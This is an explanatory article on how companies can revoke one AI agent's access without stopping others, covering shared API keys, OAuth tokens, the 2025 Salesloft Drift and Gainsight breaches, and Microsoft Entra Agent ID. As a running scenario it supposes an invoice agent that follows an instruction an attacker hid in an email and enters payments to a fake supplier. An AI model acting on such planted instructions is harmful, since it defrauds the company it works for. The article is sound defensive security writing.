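# Revoking one AI agent's access without stopping the others: identities, permissions, reapproval and retirement

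## Why cutting off one agent can stop others

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and software through which it acts. Companies give agents work that used to need a clerk or a script, such as entering invoices, answering customers or finding documents. A company that runs dozens of agents will eventually have to stop one while keeping the others working. The agent may have followed an instruction that an attacker hid in an email, made mistakes with money, or been replaced by a newer agent.

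Whether people can cut off one agent without stopping others depends mostly on how they set the agents up. When an agent connects to another system over a network, that system can usually identify it only by what it presents, such as a key. If two agents present the same key, a system that relies on the key cannot refuse one and serve the other.

### What an agent needs before it can act

Suppose an agent has to read a file in a company's document store. Somebody first creates an agent identity, a record that distinguishes this agent from all others and names an owner, the person accountable for it. The agent then needs a credential, which is a secret or cryptographic proof that the store accepts as evidence of identity or permission. The simplest kind is an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with its requests. An access token is used in much the same way but usually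 expires after minutes or hours. The agent also needs permissions, each with a scope that states which actions it covers, on which resources and for how long. For example, a permission might let the agent read but not delete files in the contracts folder until the end of March.

Checking the agent's credential is authentication, and deciding whether the agent may read a particular file is authorisation. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for digital identity), treats authorisation as the question a service really has to answer, and authentication as the source of the identity on which the answer depends. An agent can be stopped at either step. Cancelling the credential makes authentication fail wherever the agent used that credential. Removing only its permission to read the contracts folder makes the store refuse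 it that folder, but the agent can still identify itself and do the rest of its work.

### Three agents and one key

A company might have three agents. An invoice agent checks suppliers' bills against the company's orders and enters payments in the accounts. A support agent looks up customers' files and drafts replies to the customers. Both call a document-search agent, which returns matching passages from contracts, price lists and manuals.

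The invoice agent runs unattended at night, under its own authority and with its own permissions. The support agent acts for whichever member of staff has opened it, and should see only the customer files that person is allowed to see. For agents that act on a user's behalf, South recommends an access token that names both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. Many agents instead impersonate the user, so the service's log records the agent's actions as the employee's. If the agent has the employee's password, the company can shut it out only by changing the password, which interrupts her work and any other program that uses it. Some agents switch between acting under their own authority and acting for a user, so they may need both kinds of authority, and the company may want to withdraw only one.

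Suppose the three agents share one API key for a business platform that holds the accounts, customer files and documents. The finance department then finds that the invoice agent has entered payments to a supplier that does not exist.

If the security team deletes the key, the platform refuses requests from the invoice agent, the support agent and the document-search agent, because all three use the same key. Customers stop getting replies even though the problem was with the invoice agent. Cutting off agents that should have kept their access is called over-revocation. If the team leaves the key active to avoid disrupting customers, the invoice agent keeps access that it should have lost, which is under-revocation. The team can instead issue a new key, give it to the other two agents and then delete the old one. This works if the platform allows two valid keys at once and someone knows every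 place where the old key is stored. Until the old key is deleted, it still gives access to the accounts.

Switching off the program is often the right first move, and it spares the other two agents, but the key still works afterward. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) point out that a static API key does not prove identity, so any person or program that gets hold of it can call the service. They add that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If the attacker who fooled the invoice agent also copied its key, switching off the program does not stop the attacker, who can now read the customer files as well. The shared key also makes the investigation harder, because the platform's log shows one name for all three agents, so the team cannot tell from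 it which of last month's downloads the invoice agent made.

If each agent has its own identity and key, the team can delete the invoice agent's key and the platform will refuse only that agent, while the support agent keeps drafting replies. The log shows which requests used the invoice agent's key. The company can also limit each agent's permissions to what its job requires. The invoice agent doesn't need the customer files, so a thief with its key can't access them.

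Giving each agent its own key means more keys to issue, store and renew, and nobody will do that by hand for a few hundred agents. Some systems do it automatically. SPIFFE, a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, can supply an agent with a short-lived identity document and replace it before it expires. SPIFFE relies on the organisation controlling the machines the agent runs on, which South considers a serious limit for agents that work across companies. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) also proposes a short-lived, unique identity for each agent, bound to claims that other systems can verify.

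A unique identifier is of little use if nobody knows whose it is. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, used a procedure that let any program register itself with a tool server and receive credentials immediately. This made connecting easy, but according to South it also produced large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a developer or an organisation. A company in that position may not know which credentials to cancel, even though each agent has its own.

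### What separate keys leave unsolved

The document-search agent has its own key, which still works after the team cuts off the invoice agent. If the invoice agent is still running and can reach the search agent over the company's internal network, it can still get supplier contracts through it. The platform receives a valid request from the search agent. Somebody has to check, at the search agent or in front of it, who is calling and on whose authority. Deleting the search agent's key would also prevent this access, but the support agent would lose access to its documents.

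Tool servers create a similar gap. In MCP, authorisation covers the link between the agent's software and the tool server. The server must then log in to the service behind it, such as the code-hosting site GitHub, and South reports that developers often write their own arrangements for this. Ending the agent's access to the tool server does not necessarily end the server's access to GitHub. Any other agents using the server still need that access, but if the retired agent was the only user, the server is left with a working credential that no agent needs.

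Copied and passed-on tokens are harder to cut off. Many systems use OAuth, a standard that lets a person or company give a program limited access without sharing a password. The program receives an access token, which a service may accept until it expires, even after someone deletes the key used to obtain it. Long tasks add another credential to find, because an agent whose work outlasts its token needs a way to get a new one.

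An agent may also pass part of its authority to a helper, and there are two main ways to do this. It can ask a central server for a narrower token each time, which OAuth calls token exchange. Revocation is then simpler because the server controls what it hands out, but every delegation has to wait for the server. Or the agent can use a token format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the issuer may have no list of the restricted versions, and when the company revokes the first agent's access, it has no immediate way to tell every service that might accept a token derived from that agent's token. South calls revocation in such systems critical and largely unsolved.

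One partial remedy is to tie a token to a cryptographic key that the rightful program holds, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST recommends this technique, known as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, against many kinds of token theft. It does not help when the attacker is steering the agent itself, since the agent has the key. Another partial remedy, from South, is to limit how many operations a credential allows as well as how long it lasts. An agent that makes ten calls a second with a token that has five minutes left can make 3,000 more calls after someone has decided to stop it. If the token allows only fifty operations in all, the agent can perform no more than fifty, however late the revocation arrives. The number is hard to choose, because a limit low enough to matter in an emergency may also interrupt legitimate overnight work.

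Deleting an agent's credential blocks its future requests but doesn't cancel or complete work it has already started. The invoice agent may have scheduled payments for Friday, which the bank will make even if the agent no longer has a key. It may also have stopped halfway through a batch, with only some of the invoices entered in the accounts.

### Revocation and deprovisioning

So far the security team has only withdrawn a key. South separates this from the removal of the agent's identity. Revocation, in the white paper's usage, deals with the immediate termination of an agent's active session. Deprovisioning is the permanent and complete removal of its identity and of everything that the identity entitles it to. (Withdrawing a single permission before it would have expired also counts as revocation in ordinary usage.)

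The argument for keeping the two apart is that a revoked agent may leave records and permissions behind. In the example, the platform still holds a record for the invoice agent, including its permission to enter payments, and the accounts may still list it as a trusted program. Anyone with the right to issue keys could attach a new one to that record and have a working payment agent again. South describes such leftovers as a dormant but persistent threat.

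Surviving records can also be useful. If the false payments came from a badly worded instruction that someone can correct by noon, the company will want to keep the agent's record. Deleting it would mean setting up the identity and all its permissions again before the agent could be used that afternoon. For an agent that the company has retired, or whose identity an attacker may have taken over, South wants the whole identity removed. The white paper's preferred tool is SCIM, a protocol that companies already use to create and remove employees' accounts across many applications. An experimental extension would give agents their own record type, so that one delete command could start the removal everywhere and trigger the remaining steps, including the transfer of anything the agent owns.

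Deleting an identity that several agents share does more damage than deleting a shared key. If an administrator deletes the key, the company can restore the support agent and the search agent by giving them a new one. If an administrator deletes the identity record that all three agents used, the agents also lose their permissions, and somebody has to work out again what each one was allowed to do.

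The white paper requires deprovisioning to reach every connected system and leave nothing behind, but it also concedes that nobody can currently guarantee timely revocation across all systems. Deprovisioning and revocation messages are meant to travel by similar routes, including the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol for passing security events between organisations. A service that is not set up to receive one kind of message will probably miss the other too. Central deletion is better treated as the start of a process that somebody has to check in each system.

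### What NIST has asked for and recommended

NIST made agent identity a separate project in 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put a long list of questions to industry between 5 February and 2 April. They asked what information an agent's identity must contain, and whether that information should stay fixed or change with the task. They also asked how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do, and whether authorisation can change when an agent gets new tools. One question about managing keys mentions revocation in half a line, but none is about what happens to other agents when one loses its access.

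The paper comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes instructions for copying them. The proposed project covers only agents inside enterprises, where the organisation can see and control both the agents and the systems they use. Agents from untrusted outside sources are left for later. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the description of Galluzzo's (2026) conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has since released a summary of the responses and now takes comments on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

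The August post contains firmer advice. NIST recommends treating agents as entities in their own right, each with a unique identifier, credentials and permissions, and a link to the user or system that operates it. Fisher and Galluzzo wrote the post because they see people giving agents their own personal and work credentials instead. The post calls this common but gives no figure. Long-lived API keys are also often the fastest way to get a trial running. Fisher and Galluzzo want a short-lived agent's credentials to last no longer than the agent, and tokens to work only for a stated service and a narrow set of actions. They are also wary of asking a person to approve each new access, since people who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading.

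The authors acknowledge that most of this is old advice about passwords and service accounts, and they think existing standards already cover the essentials. That seems right for the company with three agents and one key, which could fix its main problem this week with products on the market. Their view is less reassuring for the document-search agent, where they point to specifications still in development, such as Transaction Tokens, which are meant to carry a permission's limits along a chain of calls.

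On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on keeping identity and access tokens out of attackers' hands. On 27 October, Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in the August series, with Fisher, Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. The demonstration project was still at the planning stage in November.

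## The Salesloft Drift breach of 2025: every customer disconnected at once

With separate keys, the company in the example could stop its invoice agent and keep its support agent. Each customer of Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, already had a separate key, which gave Drift access only to that customer's systems. When attackers stole those keys in 2025, all of Drift's customers still lost their connections, as did companies that used only other products from the same vendor.

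### What Drift held and what the attackers took

Drift answers questions from potential customers who visit a company's website (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Salesloft, an Atlanta firm that sells software for sales teams, bought Drift in 2024, according to The Record. Businesses that used Drift connected it to their other software, most often Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support correspondence.

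To make that connection, an administrator logged in to Salesforce and authorised Drift. This gave Drift an access token for that customer and a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens without another login. Drift also held credentials for other services. Krebs on Security (2025) listed Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI among the services whose tokens the attackers stole.

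Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate the breach, and posted the findings on the Clari/Salesloft *Trust Center*, its page for security notices. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code from it. They then got into Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. The tokens also worked from the attackers' own computers, so they did not have to trick the chatbot.

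From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence group concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the attackers mainly wanted more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys, and searched the stolen data for them. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift to let website visitors contact it, published a detailed account of its own case. An attacker logged in with the company's stolen credential on 12 August, spent several days counting records and checking limits, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in that text and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

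Google's group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, though the attackers may have copied data from fewer. Salesforce wrote only of "a small number of customers". Salesloft had over 5,000 customers across all its products, so we can't use that figure to work out what share of Drift's customers the attackers reached.

### How the cut-off widened

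On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every token that linked Drift to Salesforce, whether or not anyone had misused it. An administrator could restore the link in a few minutes by logging in and reauthorising Drift. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Salesloft did not mention the token theft in its notice, as Krebs on Security pointed out. Cloudflare learned only on 23 August that it was a victim.

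The first response covered every customer, but limiting it to one of Drift's functions was a mistake. On 9 August the attackers had already used tokens belonging to Drift Email, a separate integration, to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft had widened its warning to all Drift integrations a day earlier, according to Sophos' *Advisory* (2025). The original warning missed the software company Elastic. The attack did not affect Elastic's Salesforce data and nobody notified the company, but its own investigation found one mailbox exposed through Drift Email.

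The advice to reconnect also looks doubtful in hindsight. Mandiant dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September, so customers who followed the advice on 20 August may have given new tokens to a system the attackers could still enter. Salesloft has not reported any misuse of the new tokens.

From 28 August the companies cut off much more. The times for Salesforce's actions come from Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025).

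| Date in 2025 | Action | Return of service |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all tokens linking Drift to Salesforce | When each customer's administrator reconnected |
| 28 August, 04:09 UTC | Salesforce disabled Drift's connection to its platform, and also to its Slack and Pardot products | No date announced |
| 28 August | Google revoked the affected users' Drift Email tokens and disabled the link between Drift and Google Workspace | No date announced |
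| 28 August, by 19:16 UTC | Salesforce disabled the connections of all other Salesloft applications | 7 September |
| 5 September | Salesloft took Drift itself offline, which removed the chatbot from customers' websites | 16 September, with links to other services following gradually |

The customers of Salesloft's main sales platform are the clearest case of people losing service without an attack on the product they used. Salesloft's outage log, *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), reported no evidence of malicious activity in the connections that Salesforce had switched off. Salespeople could still phone, send email and book meetings, but the platform no longer recorded that work in Salesforce or received changes from it, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Salesloft's AI agents kept running. Those that research accounts and personalise emails used data copied before the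 cut-off and new activity inside Salesloft, while the one that summarises deals had only the last copy from Salesforce.

Salesforce restored these connections on 7 September, a day after Salesloft published Mandiant's finding that Salesloft's systems and Drift's were technically separate. Each customer then had to reconcile ten days of diverging records before the two systems could synchronise again. On 8 September a customer wrote in *SalesLoft SalesForce Integration Restored* (2025), a post on the company's forum, that the team was still restoring records and looking for ways to find gaps. Salesloft closed the incident on 29 October. In March 2026 Drift's owner, by then Clari + Salesloft, announced that it would gradually retire Drift and refer customers to another company's product.

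### Gainsight, three months later

On 19 November 2025 Salesforce told Gainsight, which sells software for managing relationships with existing customers, that it had seen unusual activity through Gainsight's connection to three customers' accounts. Salesforce revoked all active tokens for all of Gainsight's applications, according to its statement quoted in ITPro's *Salesforce customers face second third-party incident this year with Gainsight breach*. Two days later it expanded the list of affected customers. *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQS* (Krempges, 2025), Gainsight's archived answers from the first days, explained that each misused token gave access to only one customer's account. As with Drift, every customer was disconnected even though the tokens were separate.

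Gong, Zendesk and HubSpot then decided to disable their own connections to Gainsight. Google disabled the login clients that Gainsight used, so people who signed in to Gainsight with a Google account could not get in. Gainsight's main product began to reconnect to Salesforce on 10 December, and Gong, Zendesk and HubSpot reconnected between 18 and 24 December, according to Krempges (2025), in *Salesforce Security Advisory FAQs*, the later instalment of the same answers.

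The broad revocation also hindered the investigation. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quoted a critic who noted that when Salesforce deleted the Gainsight tokens, it also deleted the records of which users at each customer had granted access. A customer needs those records to start an investigation. Salesforce could have stopped the access just as well by disabling the tokens and keeping a record of them.

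### What separate identities would have changed

Salesloft's main platform already had an identity separate from Drift's. Giving each customer, product or function its own identity is the obvious lesson of the breach, but that separation was not enough to keep the platform connected. Salesforce had disabled Drift alone fifteen hours before it disabled everything else from Salesloft, and on 7 September it restored everything except Drift. On 28 August, however, it lacked independent evidence that someone who had broken into Drift could not also get into Salesloft.

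An outside test of that boundary, done before the breach and kept up to date, might have shortened the ten days. I doubt it would have prevented them. The attackers had entered through Salesloft's GitHub account, and Mandiant also found signs of limited reconnaissance in the Salesloft environment, so someone would still have had to check whether the boundary had held.

Separate tokens limited what the attackers could reach within each Drift customer. Google found that a Drift Email token opened only the mailboxes that a customer had connected to Drift, and no other accounts in the same company. But separate tokens did not help anyone decide which customers were safe, because a thief who reached Drift's collection of tokens could take many of them at once. To help with that decision, the vendor would also have to store the credentials separately, for example in groups encrypted with different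 keys, so that no single program could read them all. Then a theft from one group would leave the others usable, if investigators could show where the thief had been. Separate storage takes more work to run, and a chat service that answers for every customer may need access to all the groups anyway.

Separate identities for separate functions would have helped more directly. Cloudflare used Drift to take enquiries from website visitors, but the stolen credential could also export the text of its support cases. If the chatbot had used an identity that could only add new enquiries, a thief could not have used it to copy old ones. It is unclear whether Drift offered customers a permission that narrow. Cloudflare now recommends giving outside applications the least access they need, and FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, gave them the same advice for reinstalling Gainsight.

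Permissions can also limit where a credential works. Drift's legitimate traffic came from a known list of network addresses, and Salesloft told its partners to treat successful connections from anywhere else as suspect. The attackers often connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A rule that accepted Drift's tokens only from the listed addresses would have blocked those connections and helped investigators tell legitimate use from theft. But it would not have stopped requests sent from inside Drift's own cloud environment, which the attackers had entered.

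Gainsight has since split its Salesforce software into smaller packages. Its main product has one package for showing Gainsight screens inside Salesforce and separate US and European packages for moving data. Other products have their own packages. Krempges says Gainsight did this for clarity, security and easier management. The split should also let Salesforce stop European data transfers without stopping American ones, but that would be safe only if the credentials are also stored separately.

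A vendor that separates its identities still needs a fast way to revoke all of them. Salesloft did this for Drift's OAuth connections by replacing the centrally managed client keys, the secrets Drift used to identify itself to other services. This invalidated all the affected tokens. Customers who had connected Drift with their own API keys had to revoke those keys themselves in each outside service, and any customer who missed the notice left a possibly stolen key working.

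### The case for cutting off everyone

Investigators can often tell from a service's logs which tokens a thief has misused, but not which others the thief has copied and not yet used. If a vendor leaves a customer connected because its token shows no misuse, the thief may still use that token later. To leave the customer connected safely, the vendor has to show that the thief never obtained the token, which requires reliable records of what happened inside the token store. Salesloft did not have that evidence on 28 August. It had hired Mandiant only that week, and on 1 September Krebs on Security reported that it was still unclear how the attackers had obtained all the tokens.

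Waiting for signs of misuse is risky because the final theft can be quick. Cloudflare's attacker needed just over three minutes for the main export, after five days of preparation that Cloudflare did not notice at the time. Disconnecting unnecessarily is also easier to undo than waiting too long, because a company can reconnect and repair its records, at some expense, but cannot reverse the copying of its support correspondence.

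This argument is convincing for Drift, because by 28 August Google had evidence of misuse in two of Drift's functions, and the attempt to contain the problem within one of them had just failed. The argument is weaker for Salesloft's main platform, where nobody had found misuse. The effect of the wider cut-off is also hard to measure. The known thefts from Salesforce had ended by 18 August, ten days before Salesforce disabled the connections. Neither Salesforce nor Salesloft has reported an attack that disabling them prevented, which may mean either that it was unnecessary or that it worked.

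Uncertainty about whether a token store is safe can justify disconnecting every customer immediately, but that justification weakens as evidence comes in. By 8 December CrowdStrike, a security firm that Gainsight had hired, had examined five of Gainsight's other products, found no attacker activity in them, and confirmed that they were separate from the main product. Yet customers of three of the five could not begin reconnecting to Salesforce until 27 December, over two weeks later than customers of the main product, where the trouble had started. The delay seems to have come from Salesforce's approval of new installation packages, since the investigation had already cleared the products. A platform could avoid some of this delay by restoring each product as soon as someone independent has cleared it.

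Salesforce still cuts off whole applications. In June 2026 it detected unusual activity involving Klue Battlecards, an application that some of its customers had installed, and concluded that attackers might have reached some customer data. Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disabled the application's connection for every organisation that used it.

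## Microsoft Entra Agent ID: separate identities built from a common template

Drift had a separate token for each customer but kept the tokens where one thief could take many of them. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which gives each AI agent its own identity, has a similar weakness. An administrator can disable one agent while the others keep working, but agents made from the same template authenticate with the same credentials, so someone who steals one of those credentials can act as any of those agents.

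Agent ID is part of Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing the logins and permissions of employees and software. Agent ID became generally available on 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). Microsoft's tools for building agents use it, and companies can connect agents that run on other platforms, such as Amazon's.

A company could instead give an agent an ordinary application record, or a user account like an employee's. Microsoft's *Plan your agent identity architecture* advises against both. An application record can be created without listing anyone accountable for the agent. A user account puts the agent under rules meant for people, such as a second login check that it can't complete. The process that removes access when employees change jobs might also cut the agent off by mistake.

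### Four linked records

Entra describes an agent in three or four records, depending on whether the agent needs a user account.

| Record | What it holds | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | The credentials, and settings shared by all agents of one kind | Authenticates the agents and serves as their template |
| Blueprint principal | Permissions that the blueprint's agents can inherit | Represents the blueprint in one organisation and creates agent identities there |
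| Agent identity | A unique identifier, a name, a sponsor and the agent's own permissions | Distinguishes one agent from all others |
| Agent's user account (optional) | What a user account normally has, such as a mailbox | Lets the agent use systems that accept only user accounts |

Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant that several teams in one company use. The company has one blueprint for the assistant, and the teams for North America, South America and small businesses each have an agent identity created from it. An administrator can give each team's agent different permissions and see in the logs which one acted. Microsoft calls the person accountable for an agent its "sponsor" and the agent's technical administrator its "owner".

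The blueprint and its principal are separate because a software supplier can publish one blueprint for many customers. Each customer has its own blueprint principal and agent identities, while the supplier keeps control of the blueprint.

Microsoft's *Agent ID design patterns* recommends a separate identity for each agent with a distinct job, but not for each running copy. If a company runs twenty copies of its support agent to handle a busy period, all twenty share one identity.

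### How an agent gets a token

Suppose the company with the invoice, support and document-search agents has moved them to Agent ID, under one blueprint. The invoice agent has no password or key of its own. When it starts work at night and needs to reach the accounts, its software gets a token by the procedure in Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*:

1. The software sends Entra the blueprint's credential and names the invoice agent as the identity it wants to use.
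2. Entra checks the credential and returns an exchange token. The accounts service won't accept this token, which is only good for requesting another one.
3. The software sends the exchange token back to Entra, with the invoice agent's identifier and the name of the accounts service.
4. Entra checks that the exchange token comes from the invoice agent's own blueprint. If the company's policies allow the access, Entra issues an access token for the accounts.
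5. The agent sends the access token with its requests, and the accounts service uses the information in it to decide what the agent may do.

An access token names one holder and one service, so the agent needs another token to read supplier emails.

The support agent acts for an employee, which adds a step. The employee logs in to the chat program, which gets a token addressed to the blueprint and passes it to the agent's software. The software exchanges that token and its own exchange token for an access token that names the employee as the user and the agent as the program acting for her. If an agent has its own user account, that account can't log in by itself. The blueprint first takes on the agent's identity, and the identity then takes on the account.

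### Who loses access

Disabling the invoice agent's identity stops Entra from issuing it new tokens and blocks employees from using it. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that this affects only the selected identity, so the support and search agents can still get tokens. Entra keeps the invoice agent's record, so the company can re-enable the agent later. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, says a sponsor can disable an agent but needs an owner or administrator to re-enable it.

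Disabling an agent's identity removes access for all its running copies, since they share that identity. If only one of the twenty support agents is faulty, the company has to stop that copy where it runs. Disabling the identity also has no effect on an ordinary API key that the agent uses for an outside service, because that service doesn't use Entra to check the key.

The effect of removing a permission depends on where an administrator granted it. If the invoice agent's own identity has permission to enter payments, removing that permission affects only that agent, which can still read purchase orders. But administrators can also grant permissions to the blueprint principal and let every agent identity inherit them. If all three agents inherit permission to read the company's contracts, removing it from the blueprint principal takes it away from all three. To remove it from the invoice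 agent alone, the administrator would have to end the inheritance and grant the permission directly to the other two.

Inherited permissions are also easy to overlook. In June, *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series by the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, pointed out that these permissions don't appear on the identities that inherit them. An administrator who checks only the invoice agent's record may wrongly conclude that it can't read the contracts. Microsoft recommends using inheritance only for the minimum permissions that every agent under a blueprint needs.

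Disabling the blueprint stops all the agents created from it. In the example, the invoice, support and search agents can no longer get tokens, while agents under other blueprints keep working. Microsoft recommends this as a fast way to stop a whole group. If a supplier has published the blueprint to many customers, disabling it globally can also break those customers' agents, as EntraDiff records. To stop the supplier's agents only in its own organisation, a customer can disable its own blueprint principal instead.

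Administrators can also block agents with Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies a company's policies to token requests. A policy can cover selected agent identities or all those under a blueprint. For agents' user accounts, however, Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* gives only one option, which covers all agents acting as users. Blocking one of these agents this way would block them all, so disabling the faulty agent's identity is the better choice.

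A policy that blocks an agent's identity also doesn't stop the work the agent does for employees. When the support agent acts for an employee, Entra applies the policies for the employee, because the token lists her as the user. Disabling the agent's identity prevents it from getting new tokens.

### How long an issued token keeps working

These actions all prevent an agent from getting new tokens. Tokens it already has may continue to work, because many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, not whether anything has changed in Entra. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration* confirms that a deactivated ordinary application gets no new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire.

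By default, Entra gives each access token a random lifetime between 60 and 90 minutes, with an average of 75, according to Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes*. Microsoft gives these figures for applications in general and doesn't mention agents, but they probably apply to agent identities too, because an agent identity is a special kind of application record.

An administrator can reduce the token lifetime to as little as ten minutes, but the agents then have to request tokens more often, which slows them down. The administrator also has to check which policy applies, because a lifetime set for the whole organisation overrides one set for a single application.

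Entra's continuous access evaluation feature can also end a token before it expires. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Entra and the service notify each other directly of security events, so the service can refuse a token even if its signature is valid and it hasn't expired. When Microsoft introduced the feature for user accounts, it warned that notifications could take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

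The version for software covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft services such as mail and files, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Developers have to turn it on for each application. It responds when someone disables or deletes the application's identity, or when Entra rates the identity as high risk. If the feature works for agents as it does for other applications, disabling the invoice agent could end its access to supplier emails within minutes. A token for the company's own accounts service, where the false payments are, would still work until it expired.

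Removing a permission isn't on that list of events, so the invoice agent could still read mail with a token issued before it lost permission. Continuous access evaluation might prolong that access, because Microsoft may extend a token's lifetime to 24–28 hours when both the program and the service support the feature. In an emergency, disabling the identity is safer than removing a single permission, although it stops more of the agent's work.

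An administrator who suspects an application can also report it as compromised, which triggers the high-risk event. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) calls this valuable but notes that it works only if the application has the right kind of token. Entra is supposed to detect risky agents automatically, and Microsoft recommends a policy that blocks them. A July instalment of Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) quoted a Microsoft notice that all risk detections for agents were offline. At that point, a company with the recommended policy still needed a person to notice a risky agent.

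### One credential for many agents

Entra lets administrators add credentials only to the blueprint. Microsoft says in one place that each agent has its own credentials, but its other pages and Datadog's research contradict this. The agents have separate identities, and so separate permissions and log entries, but not separate credentials.

Suppose an attacker has misled the invoice agent with an instruction hidden in an email but has no access to the server or the blueprint's credential. The company can disable the invoice agent and leave the support and search agents running. If the attacker has the credential, however, Entra will accept it as proof of identity for all three agents. The attacker can then still do everything the other two are allowed to do after the company disables the invoice agent.

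The attacker could also create new agent identities under the blueprint. Every blueprint principal has permission to create, change and delete its own agents. Microsoft's *Agent ID creation channels* explains that administrators can't revoke that permission, so they have to disable the principal or remove it from the organisation. The logs are also less useful, because a request in the support agent's name may have come from the attacker.

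The company can replace the stolen credential in stages, without stopping the agents. But a new credential doesn't necessarily cancel tokens that the attacker obtained with the old one, because Microsoft's list doesn't include credential replacement either. If the attacker may still be on the server, the new credential isn't safe, and the company has to disable the blueprint, which stops all three agents, as happened when they shared an API key.

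A theft can expose many agents. Datadog puts the limit at 250 agent identities per blueprint in each organisation, and Microsoft exempts its own agent-building platforms from it. What the thief can do still depends on the agents' permissions. Entra blocks agents from receiving many of its most powerful administrative roles, but Datadog found that some sensitive ones remain available.

Keeping credentials on the blueprint means the company has fewer of them to store and renew, and nobody can revive a disabled agent by attaching a new key to its record. Security staff can also watch one place for new credentials.

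Customers can't inspect or replace the credentials for a supplier's blueprint, because the supplier manages them. A theft from the supplier could expose agents at every company that uses the blueprint. Something similar happened with Drift. Datadog recommends that customers ask whether they can create their own version of the blueprint, so that they control the credentials. If they can't, it advises them to treat any permission they give the agent as one given to the supplier.

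### One blueprint per trust boundary

Microsoft's remedy is one blueprint for each trust boundary. A trust boundary surrounds a group of agents that a single break-in would probably expose together, for instance because they run on the same server and can read the same files and secrets. Agents inside the boundary can share a blueprint, but those outside it need another blueprint with a different credential, because separate blueprints give no protection against the theft of a credential they share.

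In the example, the company could move the invoice agent to a separate server with its own blueprint and leave the support and search agents under the old one. An intruder who stole the credential from the customer-service server could then act as the support or search agent, but not as the invoice agent. The company could disable the old blueprint and still pay its suppliers.

Giving every agent its own blueprint achieves little if the agents still run on the same server, because an intruder who controls the server could take three credentials instead of one. Microsoft also points out that a company doesn't need extra blueprints to disable agents separately or to tell them apart in the logs, because agent identities already make both possible.

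Entra can't determine where a company's boundaries are, and Microsoft leaves that decision to whoever assesses the system's risks. The answer can change when someone moves an agent to a new server or gives it access to another agent's files. It also helps to ask which agents the company could do without at the same time. If the customer support agent has to keep running while the company investigates the search agent, the two need separate servers and credentials, even if they look like parts of one system.

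### SPIFFE: a certificate for each running program

The SPIFFE framework gives each program its own credentials as well as its own identity. The credentials are a certificate that states the program's name and a matching private key. Before a program gets its certificate, a helper on the same machine checks facts about it, such as which container it runs in. A central server signs the certificate. The certificate often lasts about an hour, and the helper renews it.

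If the invoice and support agents are separate programs, a thief who copies the invoice agent's key can't use it to pose as the support agent. Two copies of the support agent also have different keys, although they normally share a name. To cut off the invoice agent, an administrator deletes the entry that entitles it to a certificate. The agent's current certificate usually works until it expires, unless the services it calls refuse its name sooner.

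SPIFFE has shared points of failure too. An intruder who takes over a machine may reach the keys of every program on it, and one who steals the central signing key can issue certificates in any program's name. SPIFFE also can't give separate identities to agents that run inside a single program, because the helper gives the whole program one set of credentials. Entra can give such agents separate identities, permissions and log entries. SPIFFE leaves permissions to the services that receive the certificates, so a company would still need another system to control what each agent may do.

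### Okta: checking the user as well as the agent

Okta, another large supplier of login software, also sells identities for individual agents. Its main argument for them concerns agents that act for employees. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes a test of an assistant that could look up and change salaries. Okta set up the assistant once as an ordinary application and once with its own identity, then made the same requests on behalf of employees with different permissions.

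An engineer was allowed to see only his own pay, but when the agent ran as an ordinary application, it could get a token for him to read every salary in the company and another to change them. A compensation planner, who could read all salaries but not change any, also got a token that allowed changes. When the agent had its own identity, the server refused all three tokens because it checked each request against the employee's permissions. The finance chief, who had every permission, got everything he asked for in both versions.

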